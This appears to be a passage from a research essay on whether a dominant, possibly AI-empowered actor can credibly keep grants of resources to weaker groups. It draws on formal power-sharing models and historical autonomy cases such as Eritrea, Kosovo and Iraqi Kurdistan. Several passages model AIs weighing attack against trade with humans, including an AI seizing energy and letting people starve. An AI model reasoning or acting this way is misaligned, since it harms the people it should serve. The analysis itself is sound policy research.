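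They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Humans and AIs could then make small bargains that courts can enforce, such as a vaccine in exchange for some computing power. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000, but a side can win everything only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, and keeping the peace has become the better plan for both.

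Salib and Goldstein say this holds only if neither side knows in advance which exchange will be the last. If they knew, they would have no future trade to protect in that exchange, so the promise would fail there, and then in each exchange before it. Each side must also expect the other to choose peace, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome.

They leave out discounting and say that adding it would generally just mean more exchanges. But an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. The condition is easy to meet if the two sides trade every day, since they can then discount the future by about a fifth each year, but it is very demanding if they trade once a year.

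The model also assumes that the winner of a war gets a fixed prize, while trade keeps creating new wealth. That may be reasonable for a war that wrecks cities and factories, but it is much less reasonable for a grantor that could take a galaxy intact and use it for billions of years. In that case the relevant comparison is between b and s, and trade has to be worth more each year than the galaxy itself.

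Salib and Goldstein have evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also observe that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, yet few governments tax away the full value of their property, because this would destroy the gains from dealing with them. This is encouraging for recipients without power, but a foreign company can usually move its business to another country, while recipients living under a dominant actor would have nowhere else to go.

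### When the weaker side has nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein's model is meant for AIs of moderate power, which could hurt humans badly but would also risk something by trying. They accept that an AI which could win with trivial losses and needed nothing from humans would have no reason to cooperate, whatever rights either side had granted. They also accept that trading resources can keep the peace only until each resource has gone to whoever values it most. After that, the weaker side needs valuable work to offer.

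Salib and Goldstein think human labor might remain valuable to an AI for a surprisingly long time because of *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each party gives up by doing a job. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because doing the return herself would cost $500 in lost fees. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its machines, even if it could do the work better, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, and if the AI were short of that, Salib and Goldstein say, it would do best to seize the power supply and let them starve.

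Comparative advantage explains why a more capable party would hire a less capable one, but not why it would let the other keep property that it could take without consequences. A galaxy consists largely of matter and energy, which a grantor that wanted to expand would probably be short of. To protect a galaxy through trade, its owners would have to offer the grantor more than the grantor's own AI systems could produce with the same galaxy. If those systems are better at everything, the owners could not do this with any ordinary product.

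Recipients could still sell the grantor things whose value depends on who makes them. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might simply prefer humans to do certain tasks. A grantor might also want honest criticism, or art from a culture it did not design, and it could not make these itself however many galaxies it had. But only a grantor that already wanted other people around would buy them.

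## How much power keeps a grant in force, and when does it lead to war?

Recipients with nothing to sell could still keep their shares if the grantor would lose more by seizing the shares than they are worth. Political scientists have built formal models of a similar problem, in which a dictator promises part of his income to allies or rivals and no court can make him pay. In these models, the threat of force can make him keep his promise, but it can also lead to war.

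### Allies who can rebel

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a dictator who cannot govern alone and promises his allies a share of the income from ruling. If he doesn't pay, all they can do is rebel together in favour of a challenger, so whether he pays depends on how likely they are to win. Suppose he owes them 40 percent of the income, there is income to share nine years out of ten, the allies can see the accounts, and d is the weight he puts on next year compared with this one. If a rebellion would succeed half the time, he pays as long as d is at least 0.6. If it would succeed one time in twenty, d has to be at least 0.94. If it could never succeed, he won't pay however patient he is.

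In this model, councils and legislatures help by showing the allies how much there is to share. Without them, a ruler who has nothing to pay in a bad year appears to be cheating, and his allies may rebel by mistake. But a council does not help allies who could not rebel successfully.

Boix and Svolik illustrate this with the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union. Until the purges of 1936 to 1938, its members made the main decisions together and generally followed its rules. By then Stalin had enough power to rule alone. The formal rules hardly changed, but he now decided who attended meetings and what they discussed, often late at night and with no record. When his failing health kept him away from Moscow more often between 1950 and 1952, the others went back to regular meetings with fixed members and procedures. One case cannot prove the theory, but the formal rules changed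 too little to explain these changes in how the Politburo worked. A dominant actor would start with enough power to rule alone, as Stalin had after the purges.

### How a court lets allies act together

If the grantor took one group's galaxy, that group could do little alone. Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) explains how the group might get help from the other groups. In his model, a leader needs captains to fight off challengers, who arrive at random. Between battles, he can save money by not paying a captain. If the captains never talk to each other, only the one he cheated will refuse to fight for him again.

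Suppose the captains meet regularly at a court, where they can infer from someone's absence that something is wrong. In what Myerson calls a weak court, they all refuse to fight for a leader who has cheated any of them, so he faces the next challenger alone. In a strong court, they remove him at once.

In Myerson's example, the leader's income is 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. A leader whose captains never talk to each other cannot credibly recruit anybody once his rivals have more than about 12 captains each. With a weak court the limit is about 16, and with a strong court about 38. When every leader has a strong court and chooses the best size for his army, each has 30 captains and pays them five sixths of his income. An ambitious leader therefore has good reason to set up a court that could remove him, since otherwise nobody would fight for him.

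People who help a future grantor gain power could demand a court of this kind before the grantor wins. But a weak court works only while the leader expects challengers. In Myerson's example, where each battle has even odds, a leader with a weak court can credibly promise his captains at most 40 percent of his income. If a challenger came once a century, the limit would be about 8 percent, and if none ever came, it would be zero. A dominant actor has no challengers, and if AI systems do its fighting, it has no captains who could refuse to serve.

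Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations usually decide whether people rebel, because the stakes are so high. They put more weight on how power is distributed and what each person would gain. Even if the hundred groups held a council and swore to defend each other, their oath would not deter the grantor if none of them could hurt it.

### How much force is enough?

An invented example shows how much force a recipient needs. The grantor holds 90 units and a recipient holds 10, and a war would destroy half of whatever they fight over. If the recipient has no defences, the grantor can take the 10 intact without a war, losing almost nothing.

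Now suppose the recipient has enough force that an attempt to seize its share would have a 0.6 chance of success and cost the grantor 4. The grantor could win at most the 5 that survives the war, so its expected gain is at most 0.6 × 5 = 3. This is less than the cost, so the recipient's force deters the attempt even though the recipient would probably lose the war.

The same weapons might also work against the grantor, which is the threat-enhancing effect. Suppose an attack by the recipient has a 0.3 chance of success, and the recipient loses 4 from fighting whether it wins or not. It could expect to win 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 and to lose 0.7 × 10 = 7 from its own share. After subtracting the 4, attacking would leave it 2.5 better off. If its chance were only 0.05, it could expect to win 2.25 and to lose 9.5 from its share and 4 from fighting, so it would do much better to stay at peace.

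Let h be the recipient's chance of holding out against a seizure, and a its chance of conquering the grantor. Neither side gains by attacking if

5(1 − h) ≤ 4, which means h is at least 0.2, and

45a − 10(1 − a) ≤ 4, which means a is at most about 0.25.

Between these limits, the recipient is strong enough to protect its share but too weak to profit from an attack. If conquering the grantor is as easy as holding out against it, this safe range for h runs only from 0.20 to 0.25, so a small misjudgement on either side could mean war. If an attack is half as likely to succeed as a defence, the range runs from 0.20 to about 0.51.

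The band also depends on how much it costs to attack.

| Cost of attacking, for either side | Lowest safe chance of holding out | Highest safe chance of conquering the grantor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When the cost of war is low, a recipient needs a much better defence and weapons that are slightly worse for attacking. If conquering and holding out are equally hard, there is no safe level of power once that cost falls below 3.75.

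The problem gets harder if the 10 belongs to a hundred groups with 0.1 each. Suppose either side would lose 0.04 in an attack, the same fraction of the share as before. Each group still needs a 20 percent chance of holding out. But it has little to lose and as much to win as before, so it gains on average by attacking the grantor if its chance of success is better than about three in a thousand. Arming groups with small shares is therefore safe only if weapons that are fairly good for defence are almost useless for conquest.

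These calculations assume that recipients care only about how much they win on average, but many people would not bet their home galaxy on a small chance of ruling the universe. Suppose the recipient with 10 values each unit of conquered territory only a tenth as much as a unit of its own. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.97. Recipients who care little about gaining more territory can safely have powerful weapons, but a grantor would need some way to identify them.

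### Why a ruler might refuse to share power

Meng and colleagues give three conditions under which a self-interested ruler shares power. *Challenger credibility* means the other side can punish him if he refuses, for example by rebelling or by moving its wealth elsewhere, as medieval merchants could when kings wanted to tax them. *Challenger willingness* means the other side will keep the peace once he shares power with it. *Ruler willingness* means he prefers sharing power to refusing, even with the lost income and the limits on what he can do.

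*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) shows how these conditions can conflict. In its model, a ruler and an opposition divide a fixed income every year, forever. In most years the opposition is too disorganised to threaten the ruler. In a dangerous year it can revolt, and the ruler can offer it either a one-off payment or a permanent share of the income. The permanent share also strengthens the opposition, making a later revolt more likely to succeed. A revolt permanently destroys part of the income, and the loser gets nothing.

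In Paine's illustrations, d is 0.85 and a revolt destroys a quarter of the income. Before it receives any power, the opposition has a 60 percent chance of winning a revolt, so it can expect 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 of the original income if it revolts. If dangerous years make up more than about 35 percent of all years, the ruler can buy peace with one-off payments, because the opposition can expect another payment soon. If they are rarer, the ruler can buy peace only with a permanent share.

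But if the opposition's chance of winning were below 20 percent, one-off payments would satisfy it even if dangerous years almost never came, so the ruler would have no reason to share power. Recipients of a grant from a dominant actor would have a far lower chance than that, so a grantor that cared only about itself would give them nothing permanent.

Even when the opposition's threat is credible, the ruler may refuse to share power if sharing would make the opposition too strong. Suppose sharing would raise the opposition's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. To keep the peace afterwards, the ruler would have to leave it 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 of the income, and he would keep 0.325. He could expect only 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 from fighting now, so he shares. But if sharing made the opposition certain to win, he would keep only 0.25, so he would rather fight now.

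This war is a waste, because both sides would prefer a deal that gave the opposition 0.6 and the ruler 0.4. But once the opposition had its new power, it could demand 0.75, and it cannot credibly promise not to. So the weaker side has a commitment problem too. In general, Paine's ruler is willing to share only if

(increase in the opposition's chance of winning) × (fraction of income left after a war) ≤ (fraction that a war destroys).

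If a war would destroy a quarter of the income, the increase in power cannot be more than a third. More destructive wars allow larger transfers of power.

A war can also start when both sides want a deal. If sharing would raise the opposition's chance of winning to 0.9 and dangerous years make up between about 14 and 35 percent of all years, the opposition sometimes accepts a one-off payment and waits for a better offer next time. The ruler knows this and sometimes withholds power in the hope that the opposition will wait, but occasionally the opposition revolts instead.

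#### Half measures

Paine finds that a ruler who tries to avoid the problem by giving away a little power at first can bring on the overthrow they were trying to prevent. The first troops or ministries may raise a weak opposition to middling strength, which greatly improves its chances in a revolt but adds little to its income. The opposition then has more to gain by fighting and not much more to lose. In the model, it revolts if offered any positive amount of power below a certain minimum.

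Meng and colleagues describe an earlier model of Paine's in which a ruler may refuse to share even though sharing would keep him in office for life. By keeping the challenger as weak as possible, he delays war for a long time and collects nearly all the income until then. Paine writes in *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* that Angola's government made a similar choice after independence. It fought a civil war for decades because letting its rivals into the government would have risked a coup, the more immediate danger.

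So far the ruler could not take back what he had shared. Paine also considers a ruler who occasionally gets a chance to cancel the deal, but less often when the opposition is strong. Here too, moderate increases in the opposition's strength can keep the peace, while larger ones make the ruler unwilling to share. In one illustration, dangerous years come once in twenty years, and extra strength greatly helps the opposition defend the deal. The opposition then accepts a deal only if it would afterwards have at least an 84 percent chance of winning a revolt, and the ruler offers one only if that chance would be no more than about 93 percent. However, this opposition already had a 60 percent chance before the deal, and a recipient of a grant would start with almost none.

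### Alliances among recipients

Two recipients can be dangerous together even if it would be safe to arm either one alone. Suppose the 10 in the example above is split between two groups with 5 each. Each has a 0.05 chance of conquering the grantor alone and would lose 2 in the fighting whatever the outcome. On average, it would also gain 2.25 from victory and lose 4.75 from defeat, so it stays at peace. But together they might have a 0.3 chance of winning. By the same calculation as before, each could then expect to gain 1.25 from a joint attack.

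An alliance also makes each share easier to protect. If the grantor must fight both groups to take one group's 5, it expects to gain 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 at a cost of 4. Myerson's court is a defensive alliance of this kind, but the groups could also use its meetings to plan an attack.

Distrust of each other might stop two people from joining forces to remove a third. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, discuss a model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin in which the stronger side always wins. If three people share power and no one is stronger than the other two combined, any two could remove the third. But the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to join, and all three survive.

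When Polborn and Polborn make the outcome of a fight uncertain, peace mostly disappears. Allies join forces even though they expect to turn on each other afterwards, because each has some chance of being the last one left. A stable division of power among three people is rare in this model and requires large differences in strength. Stalin's rise followed a similar course of temporary alliances. He joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and then turned on those three.

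In the model, one party can also draw another into a war. The second strongest may attack the strongest without asking the weakest, who would have preferred peace. The weakest then joins the attacker, because otherwise it would probably have to face the strongest alone later. An ambitious group could draw its neighbours into a war in the same way if they expected an angry grantor to attack them next.

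Polborn and Polborn find almost no chance of peace between two parties. If strength counts more than proportionally in battle, the stronger side always attacks. For example, if the grantor has a strength of 90 against 10, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength, the grantor would win 98.8 percent of the time, which is better than holding 90 percent in peace. They get this result because war in their model uses up no resources and destroys nothing, whereas the safe band exists only because war is wasteful.

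A common enemy can also make sharing power safer. Paine observes that business elites in Malaysia feared communist rule, and whites in apartheid South Africa feared majority rule, so neither wanted to weaken the government by fighting over it. A dominant actor and its recipients would have no outside enemy, but the recipients might fear one another. A group that expected its neighbours to attack as soon as the grantor fell would have good reason to keep the grantor in power.

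### When the balance of power shifts

A recipient within the safe band today may be outside it in a century. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) studies a ruler who gets chances to increase his power, up to a physical limit set by things like geography and military technology. The opposition foresees this, so it has reason to fight while it still has a chance of winning. To keep the peace, the ruler must give it extra to make up for the power it expects to lose.

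The example above shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose the recipient has a 0.2 chance of conquering the grantor, which is within the safe band. Attacking would leave it with 0.2 × 55 − 4 = 7 on average, while peace leaves it with 10. But if it believes the grantor has more than a 30 percent chance of later growing strong enough to take its share, peace is worth less than 7 and it should attack now, even though the grantor may have no intention of taking anything.

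The grantor has the same problem if the recipient is growing stronger. Trying to seize the share, with a 0.6 chance of success, would lose the grantor 1 on average, so it would normally hold back. But suppose the recipient will soon have a 0.3 chance of conquering the grantor and is likely to try. The grantor could then expect to lose 27 of its 90. Striking first would avoid 16.2 of that loss on average, which far outweighs the average loss of 1 from the attempt.

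Luo finds that a ruler and an opposition can sometimes prevent such wars by agreeing on a limit to the ruler's power, which the opposition enforces by fighting if he exceeds it. Several limits may work, so the two sides have to settle on the same one. If each suspects the other of bad intentions, they may fail to agree and go to war, even though a peaceful agreement was possible.

The limit holds only if the opposition would still have reason to fight after the ruler had crossed it. If the ruler could become almost unbeatable, he would do better to ignore the limit and take all the power he can. There may be no war after that, because the opposition has so little hope of winning that a small concession is enough to keep it from fighting. The ruler has to concede the most when the two sides are more evenly matched. A dominant actor could therefore keep the peace while giving its recipients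 almost nothing.

### A grantor with no reason to be afraid

No challenger can credibly threaten a dominant actor, so these models can't explain why it would share. But if it shares out of conviction, they still describe what happens next. A recipient with enough force to deter a seizure is protected, whatever the dominant actor's reason for providing that force. The dominant actor's goodwill therefore only has to last until it has handed over enough power for the recipients to keep their shares without it.

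However, a recipient may need a great deal of power to keep its share. The example assumed that the grantor would lose 4 in a seizure. If an automated army reduced that loss to 0.1, the recipient would need a 98 percent chance of holding out. Ordinary weapons would not provide this against an opponent with nine times the resources. The grantor would have to give away so much power that it no longer dominated that recipient, unless distance or technology meant that holding a share took far fewer resources than seizing it, or the grantor could find some other way to bind itself.

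Giving recipients only part of their defences may be less dangerous when the grantor means well. The opposition in Paine's model revolts partly because the ruler otherwise keeps everything in quiet years. Recipients who already receive their shares have less reason to revolt while they wait for the rest of their defences. But they can't see the grantor's motives. If it stops halfway, they may suspect that it has changed its mind, which would give them a reason to attack before it grows stronger. A quick handover would leave less time for such suspicions.

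Conviction also makes the ruler willingness condition easier to satisfy. If sharing would make the opposition certain to win, Paine's ruler prefers war, because he expects 0.3 from fighting and only 0.25 from peace. But the opposition gets 0.75 in peace and 0.45 in war, so a ruler who values a unit of its income at more than a sixth of a unit of his own prefers peace. A grantor that cares about its recipients may therefore accept a loss of power that a selfish ruler would fight to avoid.

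## What happened to groups granted autonomy, with and without arms?

Many governments have granted regional autonomy to a minority they could probably have defeated in an open war, so these cases are a partial test of these models. In an average year since 1945, about one authoritarian regime in seven had an autonomy deal with at least one ethnic group, according to figures from Meng and colleagues. Some of the groups granted autonomy had an army or a foreign protector, and the rest relied on the government's promise.

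### When governments take autonomy back

*Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) covers ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2009 and records when groups began armed conflicts with their governments over territory. The data include 136 outbreaks in about 23,500 group-years, where a group-year is one group observed for one year.

| Group's position | Group-years | Outbreaks | Outbreaks per 1,000 group-years |
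|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy and no share in central government | about 10,500 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Autonomy only | 5,073 | 23 | 4.5 |
| Autonomy and a share in central government | 1,635 | 10 | 6.1 |
| A share in central government only | 6,291 | 3 | 0.5 |

Groups with autonomy alone began conflicts about half as often as groups with neither autonomy nor a share in central government. Cederman and colleagues' estimates, which adjust for group size, national income and other differences, imply that autonomy cut the odds of a first conflict by about three quarters. Once a group had fought its government, autonomy alone made no clear difference to the odds of another conflict, but a share in central government still cut them by almost four fifths.

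One reason they give is that a regional government may be unable to stop the central government from encroaching on its powers, whereas ministers in the national cabinet can learn of a hostile policy early and may be able to block it. Another is that war leaves behind weapons, bases and hardliners who consider autonomy too little. In the Philippines, one Moro rebel group accepted autonomy in 1996, but a more radical one kept fighting. India turned Nagaland and Manipur into full states, but armed groups there raised their demands and fought on.

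The risk of conflict was highest after a government took autonomy away. Over the next two years, the odds were about six times as high as they would otherwise have been.

*Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (Germann and Sambanis, 2020) examines how peaceful movements turn violent. It uses a list of 464 movements for self-rule in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012, and matches 289 of the 464 to data on ethnic groups. Two thirds of the listed movements never used violence. In a given year, a peaceful movement had about a 2 percent chance of turning violent, but about a 12 percent chance if the group had lost its autonomy in the previous two years. Autonomy lost long ago made groups more likely to start demanding self-rule but had no clear effect on whether they took up arms.

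The 12 percent figure is based on very few cases. The data contain only 69 group-years soon after a loss of autonomy, and violence broke out in 14 of them. Among groups that had fought before, it broke out in eight of 26 group-years, compared with six of 43 among groups that had not. After adjustment, the increase for groups with no history of violence is only about three percentage points. Groups that had fought before may be more likely to hit back because they still have weapons and networks from the last war, or because that war left more hatred.

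In the other 55 group-years, a government had recently taken autonomy away and no war broke out that year. These studies measure war, not whether groups kept what their governments had promised them, so a group that loses everything without a fight counts as a case of peace.

Governments don't revoke autonomy at random, either. They may revoke it because they expect a revolt that would have happened anyway, and Germann and Sambanis make no causal claim. A later study, *Restrictions of Ethnic Group Rights and the Violent Escalation of Self-Determination Conflicts*, covers all self-determination disputes from 1945 to 2020 and compares how the risk of violence changed where governments restricted a group's rights and where they did not. Major losses of autonomy and other restrictions raised the risk by similar amounts. This method accounts for lasting differences between groups, but the result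 could still be distorted if governments crack down because unrest is already growing.

Similarly, if governments grant autonomy mainly to groups they fear, it will seem to prevent less conflict than it does. Cederman and colleagues tried to correct for this using colonial history. Britain often ruled through local chiefs, while France governed from the centre, so large groups in former British colonies are more likely to have autonomy for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are. In these former colonies, a simple comparison shows almost no effect of autonomy, but the corrected estimate shows a clear reduction in conflict. The colonial pattern predicts autonomy only weakly, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

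The correction also suggests that many groups got autonomy because they were dangerous. They had some power beforehand, whereas recipients of a dominant actor's grant would not.

### Eritrea and Kosovo

Eritrea had almost no power of its own. The United Nations joined this former Italian colony to Ethiopia in 1952 as a self-governing unit with its own parliament, police and flag. Emperor Haile Selassie's government controlled defence, foreign affairs and the currency. Over the next ten years it gradually took over the rest, and in November 1962 it abolished the federation with the consent of an Eritrean assembly it had put under heavy pressure.

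The UN had designed Eritrea's autonomy and could have objected when Ethiopia ended it. The United States armed Ethiopia and could have put pressure on the emperor, but it also had a communications base in Eritrea and wanted his friendship. Neither intervened, and the UN's promise gave Eritrea little protection once the UN had lost interest.

However, some Eritreans had taken up arms in 1961, while Ethiopia was still dismantling their autonomy. They won the war in 1991, and Ethiopia lost its entire coastline when Eritrea became independent in 1993. If the emperor had foreseen this, he might have left the federation alone. The Eritreans turned out to be able to inflict heavy losses on Ethiopia for taking their autonomy, but such power protects a share only if the grantor recognises it beforehand.

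Kosovo, a mainly Albanian province of Serbia, had better institutional protection. Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution gave it a government, an assembly and a vote in the federation's eight-member presidency. In March 1989, with tanks and police in the streets, the assembly approved changes that returned most of Kosovo's powers to Serbia. Serbia dissolved the assembly the following year.

The other members of the federation could have been expected to enforce Kosovo's autonomy, but Serbia took control of Kosovo's vote in the presidency instead of abolishing it. Serbia then controlled four of the eight votes: its own, Kosovo's, that of its other province, Vojvodina, and that of its ally Montenegro. Cederman and colleagues found that a seat in the central government was most effective against war, but a seat doesn't protect a group if the grantor can choose who sits in it.

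Kosovo's Albanians resisted peacefully for most of the 1990s. Full-scale war came only in 1998, long after the two-year period in which Germann and Sambanis looked for violence. Kosovo got an outside enforcer only after a guerrilla army had started the war. In 1999, ten years after Kosovo lost its autonomy, NATO bombed Yugoslavia until its forces left the province.

### Guarantees from outside

Rebels who lay down their weapons at the end of a civil war also have to trust a stronger party. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is why such wars usually continue until one side wins. Countries that make peace can keep their armies, but the sides in a civil war have to merge theirs, and whoever disarms can no longer punish a broken promise. Robert Mugabe, then a rebel leader in Rhodesia, said in 1977 that he would let his opponent have every seat in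 parliament as long as the rebels controlled the army.

Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years. In six of the wars, an outside power guaranteed the safety of both sides, and all six ended in successful settlements. Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, only two did so. Outsiders may prefer to guarantee deals that would have held anyway, so Walter also compared just the 17 wars in which the two sides negotiated. All six with a guarantee succeeded, compared with two of the eleven without one. If guarantees made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 440 tries.

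But five years is a short test. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement, which Syrian troops enforced, as a success, although most histories date the end of Lebanon's civil war to 1990. Walter also counts the 1972 agreement between Sudan's government and southern rebels. Its outside guarantee was the weakest of the six, and the guarantor was Haile Selassie, who had abolished Eritrea's autonomy ten years earlier. But the agreement had some of the most detailed domestic protections. The South got its own government and enough tax revenue to run it, and southerners made up half of the army's southern command.

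Sudan's peace lasted eleven years. In 1983 southern soldiers mutinied when the government tried to move them north. They seem to have understood that their autonomy depended on where they were stationed. President Nimeiri, who had made the peace agreement, then abolished the southern region. The war that followed lasted until 2005 and led to South Sudan's independence in 2011.

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises from other states. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and by 1996 Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia. The three governments called their promises assurances, and none committed to defend Ukraine. They agreed to consult each other if questions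 arose and, if Ukraine faced a nuclear threat, to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022.

It isn't clear that the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and both Russia and the United States would have had reasons to stop Ukraine from gaining control of the weapons. Ukraine's conventional army held Kyiv in 2022, with Western weapons and intelligence. Ukraine was also a sovereign state, not the recipient of a grant. But its experience is a warning to any recipient that a grantor asks to disarm in return for a promise, especially if the grantor can veto enforcement of that promise.

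### Recipients who kept their weapons

Iraq's Kurds have their own army, the Peshmerga. Baghdad promised them autonomy in 1970, but war broke out again in 1974, and their revolt collapsed a year later when Iran, their main backer, made a deal with Iraq. The Kurds gained lasting self-rule only after 1991, when American, British and French aircraft kept Saddam Hussein's air force away. *Iraq's KRG announces unification of Peshmerga forces* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Iraq recognised the Peshmerga as part of its national security forces after the 2003 invasion.

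The Peshmerga also used their strength to expand Kurdish territory. In 2014, when the Iraqi army fled from the Islamic State, they took the oil city of Kirkuk, which both the Kurds and the Iraqi government claimed. In September 2017 the Kurdish government held a referendum in which more than 90 percent voted for independence. Within weeks, Iraqi forces took back Kirkuk and most of the other disputed land. Peshmerga loyal to one of the two main Kurdish parties withdrew from Kirkuk largely without a fight, and the United States, which had opposed the vote, did not step in. After further clashes nearer the border of the recognised Kurdish region, the two sides stopped fighting.

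So the Kurds lost most of what they had added by force but kept the region the constitution granted them. This fits the idea that some range of power is enough to protect a share but not to enlarge it. But it is hard to tell how much the Peshmerga achieved by themselves, because an outside power helped arm them and Baghdad also needed that power's support.

This was still true in 2026. On September 21 the Kurdish government announced that all Peshmerga would serve under one ministry, ending decades of division between forces loyal to the two parties. *Iraq's Kurdistan region unifies Peshmerga forces under one command* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that the change met a key American demand for continued military aid. *Hikûmeta Îraqê û Herêma Kurdistanê li ser 17 xalên ewlehiyê li hev kirin* (PeyamaKurd, 2026) reports that Baghdad and the region had agreed on 17 security points earlier that month.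 These included two joint brigades to close gaps between the two sides' forces, and support for the Peshmerga in guarding the border with Turkey.

#### Do armed settlements last longer?

Hartzell and Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) examines the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. It distinguishes four kinds of power that a settlement can share or divide: political, territorial, military and economic. The more of these a settlement covered, the longer peace tended to last.

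Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) find in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"* that the way a war ends determines whether the sides share power, and that power-sharing rules do not prevent another war. If they are right, the balance of force may keep the peace, and the written deal may mostly record that balance. Armed groups would then get better terms because they are armed, and an unarmed group given the same terms would not be as safe.

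Many settlements deal with the rebels' weapons by bringing the rebels into the national army. *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination* (Glassmyer and Sambanis, 2008) finds that this has no significant effect on peace in the short or long run, often because governments carry out the agreements badly. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examines 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 and finds that peace was more likely to last where the sides fully carried out the military terms. These findings are compatible, but the governments that fully carried out their agreements may have been the ones that already meant to keep them.

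Glassmyer and Sambanis also conclude that integration works more through economics than through security. Former fighters get paid jobs, but from the government they might one day need to resist. They no longer form a separate army that could defend their group, as the Peshmerga can.

Some rulers have armed their partners without losing power to them. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by rebels broke down less often and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. Their leaders more often appointed a defence minister, usually a senior figure from the rebellion. Meng and Paine think a long war forces a leader to give commanders real authority, and that their shared history then makes deals between them credible.

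This is the most encouraging evidence that a ruler can give others the means to overthrow him and still be safe. But the commanders had won the war alongside their leader and probably wanted much the same things, whereas a dominant actor would be arming groups chosen for their different values. The leader also needed the commanders to win, while a dominant actor might not need anyone. Rebels who can win a long war may also be unusually well organised, which could make their regimes last longer whether or not they share power.

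### Rulers who needed taxes, soldiers and allies

Some groups have kept their autonomy without weapons. In 1921 the League of Nations decided that the Åland Islands, whose people spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden, should stay with Finland but govern themselves. The islands have no troops, and they have kept their autonomy even though the League dissolved in 1946. But Finland is a democracy with independent courts, and it has had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with Sweden.

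During the Biafran war of 1967 to 1970, Nigeria's government offered the Igbo, who were trying to secede, an amnesty, jobs in the federal service and mainly Igbo police in their areas. According to Walter, the Igbo refused to settle because they feared a massacre and no outside power would guarantee their safety. The government then won the war and could have done as it liked. But it declared an amnesty, took Igbo back into the civil service and rebuilt some of the destroyed areas. Cederman and colleagues note that the war had not resumed more than forty years later. Many Igbo never recovered the savings and houses they had lost, but the government treated them much better than they had feared, even though they could not enforce its promises.

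The Nigerian government wanted to keep the country together, with millions of Igbo working, paying taxes and staffing offices. In most of the other cases too, rulers needed help that others could refuse, or faced opponents who could hurt them. Ethiopia needed soldiers willing to fight in Eritrea year after year. Iraq's government needed American support, and Yugoslavia could not stop NATO's aircraft. A dominant actor with AI might face none of these pressures, and it could use surveillance to find a revolt like Eritrea's while it still involved only a few people with rifles.

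Walter's results look much worse for recipients in a world with a dominant actor, because all six guarantees came from an outside power and no such power would exist. That leaves two successes in eleven negotiations, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter attributes both to neither side having an organised army of its own with which to launch a surprise attack. A dominant actor could launch one whenever it liked, so even these two cases offer recipients little reassurance.

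On the other hand, a dominant actor might have fewer reasons to break its word. Governments often revoke autonomy because they fear that the region will secede, that other minorities will demand the same, or that a rival country will use the region against them. An actor that no one could threaten would have none of these fears, and it would have a universe to divide, far more than any government has had. If past governments broke their word mainly out of fear, history makes the recipients' prospects look worse than they are. But if they mainly wanted land, ports and oil, a dominant actor that wants as much as possible would have the same motive and far less to stop it.

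Autonomy is not much safer when the same grantor stays in power. Haile Selassie and Nimeiri each abolished autonomy that had begun under their own rule. Eritrea's arrangement lasted ten years, Sudan's eleven and Kosovo's fifteen, and the promise to Ukraine held for about twenty. Åland's autonomy has lasted just over a century, but a grant of galaxies would have to last for millions of years.

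## Could an aligned AI of their own protect recipients without threatening others?

The Peshmerga used the same troops to defend the Kurdish region and to capture Kirkuk. Recipients of shares from a dominant actor would probably depend less on soldiers than on AI, which could check contracts, guard computers and direct weapons. Suppose each of the hundred groups had a capable AI *aligned* with it, meaning that the AI reliably did what the group wanted. Each group's AI might help it keep its share, but might also alarm the grantor and the other ninety-nine groups, as a growing army alarms neighbouring countries.

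### The security dilemma

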